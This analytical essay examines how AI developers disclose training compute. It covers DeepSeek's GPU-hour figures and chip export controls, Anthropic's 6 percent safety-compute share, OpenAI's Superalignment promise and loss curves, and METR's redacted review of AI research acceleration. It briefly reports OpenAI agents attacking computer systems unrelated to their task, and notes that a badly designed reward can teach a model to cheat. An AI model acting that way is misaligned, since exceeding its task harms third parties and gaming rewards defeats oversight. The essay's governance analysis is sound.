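The pretraining hours come to 9.6 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Its links to other chips are slower, but its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is the same, about 989 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek's chips ran at 35 percent of that peak, within the usual range of 30 to 50 percent. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and the chips reached only 17 percent of that higher peak. That is low but believable, since some steps still needed more precise numbers and the chips had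 to keep exchanging data.

Meta's figures are a better test of DeepSeek's count. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times DeepSeek's total. The training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each of Meta's chips averaged about 342 trillion operations a second, almost the same as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek needed fewer chip hours because of its model's design, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token, compared with Llama's 405 billion.

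*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted that training would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It used general formulas and a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter instead of DeepSeek's own token count. The agreement with DeepSeek's published GPU-hours depends on an assumed chip speed and on the coincidence that the rule of thumb gave a token count close to DeepSeek's.

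These checks show that the figures are consistent but do not quite prove them true. Anyone can count the parameters in the downloaded model, whereas DeepSeek is the only source for the 14.8 trillion tokens. If it had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours, the calculated speed per chip would be the same. The pretraining total is also exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours that DeepSeek reports per trillion tokens, so DeepSeek probably calculated the total from a measured rate rather than recording it directly.

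### The cost of one run

The $5.576 million is what the successful run would have cost at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It excludes salaries and the cost of ideas that failed. Estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, all its research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million at the same rent, which fits the low end of those estimates.

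Many people compared the $5.6 million with other companies' costs anyway. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4, which makes V3 look 9 to 18 times cheaper. But GPT-4 was an older model trained on older chips, and its cost is an outside estimate. V3 used about a sixth of the FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which is still a large saving.

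In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors around the world sold technology shares because they feared that cheaper models would threaten the leading companies, CTV News reports. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure for V3 a month earlier, so the figure cannot have caused the fall by itself. R1's performance drew attention to the figure, and some people mistook it for the cost of catching up with OpenAI. DeepSeek had labelled it correctly but had not published a larger total that people could quote instead.

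Critics disputed how many chips DeepSeek had. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of US export controls. He offered no evidence. The Decoder reported that US officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorisation.

But Wang and DeepSeek could both have been right, because a large stock of chips would not make the count of hours false. With 50,000 H100s, DeepSeek could have done all 2.788 million hours of V3's training in 56 hours and used the chips for something else the rest of the year. A stock that size would have disproved only the popular idea that DeepSeek was a tiny operation working on a few million dollars, which DeepSeek had not claimed in its paper.

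### The R1 figure

In September 2025, DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1, $294,000 on 512 H800 chips, in supplementary material to a *Nature* paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was on top of the roughly $6 million for the V3 base model. According to *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, a blog post about the supplement, the chips ran for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and 80 hours to train R1. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $285,000, nearly all of the $294,000.

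Some of the press repeated the earlier mistake with a smaller number. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* put the cost at $294,000. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* said the figure had apparently disproved a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a model could one day cost $100 billion. But $294,000 is about 5 percent of the reported cost of training V3 and R1 together, and even that combined cost leaves out the experiments.

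Each of the two accounts also omits the training covered by the other. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 during post-training, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to include training that model.

### Export controls and the chip inventory

DeepSeek risked little by publishing the training hours for a run. It had already disclosed the parameter and token counts, from which anyone can work out the FLOP, so the hours added only information about how fast the chips ran. Publishing the hours also advertised its engineers' skill.

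Publishing a full inventory would have been much riskier because of American export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them, and selling H800s to China became illegal too. Whether a sale was lawful depends on the chip and the date. According to The Decoder, Nvidia said that DeepSeek's H800s had arrived before the restrictions took effect. DeepSeek has acknowledged using older A100s for preparatory work on a smaller model. A complete list with purchase dates would show whether it had any other chips, and a single H100 on the list could be evidence against the supplier.

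Disclosing even a lawful inventory of chips could cause trouble for DeepSeek. Politicians in Washington could use a large inventory to argue for stricter controls, and customers and rivals would see from a small one that the company was short of compute. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The export rules also keep changing. In January 2026 the US government set terms for licensing some chip exports to China. Under one of the terms listed in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

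DeepSeek can reasonably decline to give a foreign government a list of its lawful chip purchases, since that government might use the list to block future ones. That reason doesn't justify hiding unlawful purchases, and outsiders can't tell which kind DeepSeek is keeping secret. US officials can learn more than the public because they can ask Nvidia what it sold and to whom, though they would still miss smuggled chips, the main gap in what Nvidia could tell them. The operators of China's state supercomputers probably have similar reasons for secrecy.

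### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully import. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, in May 2026 BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply the advanced chips themselves to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. According to Quartz (2026), the guidance was prompted by suspicion that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

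A rule that took effect on 19 November extends the controls to rented compute. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned from there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

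Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have been well above the threshold, and the 512 that trained R1 would have been below it. A developer that stayed just under the threshold could repeat all of V3's training in about five months, but could not carry out the much larger training runs of 2026.

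The rule makes rented compute almost as awkward to disclose as owned chips. If a Chinese developer writes in a technical paper that it trained a model on 2,000 rented H100s in Malaysia, it may give BIS evidence against the data centre. It may also give the data centre's suppliers knowledge that obliges them to seek a licence. Old runs are not clearly safe to disclose either, because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes contestable assertions in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals. Data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much compute each one gets. Some of that information should reach BIS in licence applications, so the US government may learn more about Chinese companies' compute while the public learns less.

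### What Chinese developers disclosed in 2026

DeepSeek has become less open about hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the next generation, still gives enough information to work out the pretraining compute. The larger model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which makes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. But the introduction has no table of hours like the one for V3, and the description of the training setup doesn't identify the chips or give the size of the cluster. At V3's speed the run would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours, or more than five months on V3's cluster, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones.

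Commercial secrecy does not explain this choice very well, since the same report describes the model's design in detail, down to the learning rates. Export controls explain it better, because hours and chip types would help somebody estimate DeepSeek's hardware. DeepSeek may also have been tired of seeing its numbers misread.

The pretraining figure also covers a smaller share of the training than it did for V3. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Post-training took 0.2 percent of V3's hours and probably a good deal more of V4's, but an outsider can't calculate it from the pretraining tokens. The omission could matter legally, because the pretraining estimate is only 3 percent below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 6ND rule is not accurate enough to show whether the model is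 above or below it.

Much of what emerged in 2026 about Moonshot's and Alibaba's compute came from the press and unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If compute alone limited its pace, at least half of Moonshot's capacity would be abroad. The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate, but Moonshot would probably disclose less than this in a technical paper. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Neither story gives the training compute of a model.

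Z.ai discloses more about its spending in its Hong Kong investor documents. The Business Times' sources say its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, will have roughly 3 trillion parameters, but the parameter count alone is not enough to estimate the model's training compute.

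## Anthropic's published shares of compute

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed, among other steps, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress. Outsiders can't tell whether companies are keeping such an agreement without some knowledge of what happens inside them, and on 17 September, a few days after the essay, Anthropic published some measurements of itself.

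Anthropic measured how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's aim to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Anthropic published percentages for its research as a whole, without the total, whereas DeepSeek had published hours for a single model.

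### The July estimate

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12 percent. Both figures are estimates for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and exclude compute for serving customers.

The 6 percent figure is based on the purpose of the work and the 12 percent figure on who directs it. An experiment that an AI agent ran for a safety team could in principle count toward both, so the two figures can't safely be added to conclude that the other 82 percent was ordinary research led by people.

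Anthropic had possible limits in mind for each share. Companies could reserve some compute for safety, or cap the share that AI research agents may use. Such a cap would need to specify whether the experiments that agents start count toward their share. An agent might use a hundred GPU-hours deciding what to try and then start an experiment that takes ten thousand, so counting the experiment could change the share enormously.

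Wheatley also quotes Anthropic's reason for choosing compute, that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of total compute, since chips, electricity and cloud bills all leave traces outside the company. Those traces don't show how a company divided its chips between teams in one week of July. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its measurements of this division from inside the company. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors would also have to verify the chip inventory, in case some chips were hidden.

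### Shares without totals

Because Anthropic publishes percentages rather than totals, a competitor who reads that safety took 6 percent of compute can't tell from that figure how many chips Anthropic has or how large a model it could train. The categories are also too broad to show which ideas Anthropic's researchers are pursuing.

Because of the same omission, readers can't tell how much safety research Anthropic does. The table shows three ways a hypothetical company with a million H100-equivalents in research might change over the following year.

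| Situation | Research compute | Safety share | Safety compute | Other research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 6% | 60,000 | 940,000 |
| The company triples its research compute | 3,000,000 | 6% | 180,000 | 2,820,000 |
| It moves research chips to serving customers | 600,000 | 6% | 36,000 | 564,000 |
| It halves its other research | 530,000 | 11% | 60,000 | 470,000 |

In the second and third rows the company reports the same 6 percent, although its safety teams have three times as much compute in one and 40 percent less in the other. In the last row the share nearly doubles, although the safety teams get no additional compute. That case is realistic, because Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down, and a slowdown in other research would by itself raise the safety share.

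The share is still useful. If the worry is that capabilities are outpacing safety research, the ratio of compute between the two is probably more informative than the amount used for safety alone. The amount matters more for what a safety team can attempt, because some experiments need a large model, and a team with too few chips can't run them whatever its share.

Anthropic's prospectus, which became public the following month, removed some of the protection. The third-quarter compute bill of $9.863 billion averages about $750 million a week. If research took half of that, as Epoch AI estimates it did at OpenAI in 2025, safety work cost about $23 million in an average week and AI-led research about $45 million. If research took between 30 and 70 percent, the safety figure would be between $14 million and $32 million. The true figure for July is probably towards the lower end, because Anthropic's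 spending was rising quickly and July was the first month of the quarter. Anyone can now estimate the figure to within a factor of two or three, so Anthropic would lose little by publishing the total for that week.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Anthropic classified its own work, and a lot of AI research is hard to classify. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 30 percent of a company's research compute, and a tenth of that goes to honesty and harmlessness. Reclassifying that tenth as safety research would raise a safety share of 6 percent to 9 percent without any change in the experiments.

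Two months later, Westover and Sheffield (2026) made a useful attempt at a definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a rule that companies can't evade by redescribing their work. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their compute on safety. Where the boundary is unclear, they would rather misclassify a safety project as capabilities work than the reverse. They also say that no classification can identify exactly which activities end up improving capabilities.

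Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so it has an incentive to be generous in classifying compute as safety work. But a company inflating the share would surely have reported more than 6 percent, which is some reason to think that Anthropic used a fairly strict definition, or at least didn't stretch a loose one very far. This incentive would grow if governments or companies made the share a binding requirement.

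The safety share also depends on which week is measured. If the hypothetical company's safety teams use 60,000 chips and its other researchers use 540,000, the share is 10 percent. In a week when the company also uses 400,000 chips to train a new model, the share drops to 6 percent. Anthropic released new models in June and August, so July may well have been a busy month for training. If so, the usual safety share could be higher than 6 percent. If the week instead fell between training runs, the usual share could be lower.

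The July figures cover a period before Amodei's essay, so they give a baseline for judging later changes. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into security and alignment research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. If Anthropic published the same two shares for a week in January, classified in the same way, readers could see whether its use of compute had changed in line with the announcement.

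### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20 percent and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The report cited about half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

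The promise was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2023 is 0.04 gigawatts, or 2 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later. "Secured" might also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would make the promise larger. The promise could mean a fifth of that capacity throughout the four years, or a fifth in total, which OpenAI could spread thinly over the period or leave until the end.

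This makes OpenAI's 20 percent difficult to compare with Anthropic's 6. If half of the 1.4 gigawatts OpenAI's memo gave for Anthropic went to research, 6 percent of that half would also be about 0.04 gigawatts. Anthropic had probably grown by July, but on these rough figures, the 6 percent it reported in 2026 was about as much power as the 20 percent OpenAI promised in 2023, and the newer chips would do more computation with that power.

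OpenAI had published no record of its compute use, so outsiders had to choose between the company's promise and what unnamed current and former staff said. The staff are more believable, since there were several of them and Leike's public complaint matches their account. Still, OpenAI could have answered that compute used by other teams for alignment work also counted, and no outsider could have disproved it.

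Percentages like Anthropic's would not have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise. It had promised a fraction of a fixed amount of compute, while a share of current compute changes with everything else the company does. Checking the promise would have required OpenAI's total for July 2023, the chip-hours the team received each month, and a rule about whose work counted. OpenAI could have published the 2023 total by 2025 with very little commercial risk, since that total was by then about a tenth of what the company had.

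### The loss curves

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of figure, the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased internal model. The figures appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining loss is a model's prediction error, measured before reinforcement learning starts, and OpenAI had previously plotted it for GPT-4. Pachocki wanted developers to use it as a shared measure of progress, and proposed that each company promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He conceded that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but argued that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

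Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated. The model reads a text and gives a probability to each token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.732 for the internal model. If OpenAI calculated these figures as Raschka describes, the typical probability given to the correct next token was about 40 percent for GPT-4o and about 48 percent for the internal model.

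The curve helps answer a question that OpenAI left open in 2025, whether bigger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and means that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3.

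Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change in pretraining loss for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the released models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR put the acceleration at four to ten times, and that scores on a broad index of capabilities did not speed up as much.

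The curve's horizontal axis shows dates, though Raschka would have preferred training compute in FLOP. In the formula that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, each tenfold increase in compute removes less loss than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have flattened the curve. It steepened instead, so OpenAI must have started increasing its compute much faster, found better methods, or trained on data more like the code in the test. OpenAI knows which explanation is right, and the answer greatly affects how long the trend can last.

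Part of the bend may instead be a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. If each token now covers more text, it is harder to predict, and an uncorrected curve would understate the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. This could not explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

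Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan published the loss of its models since Claude 1. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Anthropic's loss curve is less like OpenAI's than the press coverage suggests. According to the values in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, about 0.043 a year, or two or three times the early rate. The best released model, Fable 5.2, reached only 0.237. These rates rest on a few end points, and choosing different ones could change them, but the change in rate is far smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold change.

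### Why publish the result and keep the compute

There is a reasonable case for publishing loss rather than compute. Kaplan argues that better methods have driven so much recent progress that training compute is now a poor guide to what a model can do. Someone trying to slow the development of the most capable models would want a measure that reflects those improvements.

But Kaplan also explains what loss does not measure. The table uses OpenAI's losses and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

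| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, and thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. A company could also deliberately make its loss look worse with almost no downside, since customers never see it. An allocation that listed pretraining and reinforcement learning separately would show companies moving compute from one to the other, which loss curves can't show.

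Besides the respectable reasons, a company has self-interested ones for publishing its loss without the compute. A falling loss makes it look successful, while the compute might make it look extravagant. Rivals would also need both numbers to work out how efficient its methods are. And because each company measures loss on its own private text, rivals can't compare their own models' loss with the published figure. For GPT-4, OpenAI did at least plot loss against compute, though without giving the unit of compute.

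On the day of Kaplan's article, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said on social media that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心. He said that many had used far less, and that the models below 10²⁶ included some that had advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is only an upper bound, and "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models, but it is still more informative than the loss curve. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours and would cost between $105 million and $211 million at the prices used earlier. That is about 1 or 2 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter, so most of the money must have gone on other things, such as serving customers, experiments, synthetic data and additional runs. Because 400,000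 H100s could finish a run of that size in about a week, the week Anthropic chose for its July snapshot could have contained a whole training run or none.

McCandlish's statement revealed to competitors that a company can build leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the kind of fact about efficiency that a developer would usually want to hide. It also supported Anthropic's case for a lower compute threshold in AI safety laws. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic had been asking for 10²⁵ since June. Evidently Anthropic thought that making this argument was worth the commercial disadvantage. Publishing the exact totals would have strengthened the argument by showing how many of its models a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover.

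## METR's confidential review at Anthropic

Anthropic measured all of these figures itself and chose which to publish. In the same months, it also let outsiders read confidential records and publish their conclusions. A team from METR, the non-profit that measured the acceleration in OpenAI's loss curve, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

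METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI doing AI research. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade.

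### How METR arrived at "about twice"

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

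METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and it could date each model by the day most employees got to use it. No outside analyst had this evidence. With these extra data points, a lasting change of pace looked more likely than a single jump. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's own test results.

The benchmarks alone are consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to almost a tripling. Most of the team settled on a factor of two after weighing other evidence, some of which is not public, and METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

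METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, if models were improving at twice the old rate, the other causes alone would have brought the rate to about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

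METR was much surer about compute. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. METR could publish that conclusion without revealing how much compute Anthropic had used.

Readers can partly check METR's conclusion against Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was 3.8 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, close to the fourfold yearly growth that Josh You found since 2023. So the growth rate of spending hardly changed around October 2025, when the models began to improve faster. Spending in the third quarter was 2.2 times the quarterly average for the first half, compared with about 1.7 times at the usual growth rate, but about half of it went on expensive compute bought at short notice. These figures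 include the cost of serving customers, so they support METR's conclusion only loosely.

Another possibility remains if the data METR saw covered only the runs that produced models. Anthropic could have moved compute into experiments and found better methods sooner as a result. Compute would then have contributed to the acceleration without training runs growing any faster.

### What Anthropic removed

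Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Under its stated approach to transparency, METR could also tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

The terms for the November assessment were better than those METR had worked under two months earlier. For a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers of that summary can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed, while readers of the November assessment at least know that evidence is missing.

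Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR had trouble even describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying they protected commercially valuable details that competitors could use to speed up their own work.

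This reason is more specific than the one OpenAI gave for its silence on GPT-4. A rival with plenty of chips could benefit from knowing which methods had sped up Anthropic's research, and Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. But Anthropic would have removed the same passages for commercial reasons alone, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety motive mattered.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting the same performance from less compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below compares what METR examined with what readers learned.

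| Subject | What METR saw | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores of released and unreleased models | Growth rates, with their ranges |
| Training compute | Internal data | Faster growth did not cause the acceleration |
| Algorithmic progress | Estimates | Only that METR had seen them |
| Bottlenecks | Details | METR found none that would prevent further acceleration |
| Forecasts | Details | Only that METR had seen them |
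| Safety's share of compute | Too little to reach a conclusion | Anthropic had dropped the check |

Compute figures are not named among the withheld items, but they did not reach the public either, since press accounts of the assessment give METR's conclusion about training compute without a FLOP total or growth rate. Anthropic may have removed such figures under a broader heading, such as intermediate measures, or METR may have left them out itself. Removal by Anthropic is quite likely, because three weeks earlier the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given "compute or training information" as an example of what it could not share publicly.

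Anthropic would also have had trouble publishing the growth of its training compute while hiding its algorithmic progress. The two are connected through effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed to match a new model:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in efficiency

If training compute triples between two models and effective compute grows twelvefold, efficiency has improved fourfold. Outsiders could work out the efficiency gain by combining their own estimates from benchmark scores with a published growth rate, just as they could with a published FLOP total.

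Anthropic had previously told METR how much effective compute had grown between models, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, and METR commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. In November 2026 METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions but did not endorse it.

A month after the assessment, McCandlish announced that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic did remove compute figures in November, it can't have thought a rough upper limit was very dangerous to disclose.

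The finding on bottlenecks is especially hard to judge without the evidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and Chan and Huamani mention compute restrictions among the kinds of obstacle it did not find. Yet Anthropic had been buying compute at short notice in the third quarter. Those purchases may have ended the shortage, or customers' demand may have caused it while research had enough chips all along. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, though METR may know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the redaction here but still treats the finding as one of METR's central conclusions, and writes that the assessment led many people to expect rapid self-improvement sooner.

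### The compute check that Anthropic dropped

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR reached a conclusion. The eleven-week project reached its midpoint about 20 September, three days after Anthropic published its estimate that safety took 6 percent of its research compute.

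Fear of helping competitors does not explain this decision well, because Anthropic had already published the percentage and METR could have confirmed it to within a point or two without revealing anything else. The reason may be innocent. Agreeing on which experiments counted as safety work could have taken the two sides weeks, and Anthropic may have preferred to leave the job to a later team. The check might also have shown that the 6 percent figure was wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule that out, and Anthropic could have prevented the suspicion by letting METR finish.

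### Who controls what evaluators publish

In his September essay, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

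The companies also worried that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. One of the people said the negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at once. Both measures would make the reviews less useful, because staff may be less frank with a colleague watching, and an evaluator who knows several companies can more easily recognise when one is doing something unusual.

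A third person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. METR's November assessment is an example, because estimates of algorithmic progress would help both a rival and a reader trying to judge how quickly AI might start improving itself.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. In Cotra's view, readers will have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra wants outside scientists to form their own views, partly because they gain less than company staff from faster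 progress. Published evidence would also show which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

Cotra also hopes that companies will learn safety practices from each other's published evidence, since competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share such details in private. Anthropic redacted evidence because competitors would learn from it. Each position makes sense for a different kind of evidence. A method for monitoring AI agents does more good the more companies copy it, but a method for training models faster does not, at least for anyone who wants the industry to slow down. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out to protect intellectual property, but the November assessment still fell well short of what Cotra hopes for. METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

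Anthropic did not break Amodei's promise as he worded it. METR published its key findings, including some that Anthropic could have been expected to dislike. But the dispute was mostly about evidence, which the promise did not cover.

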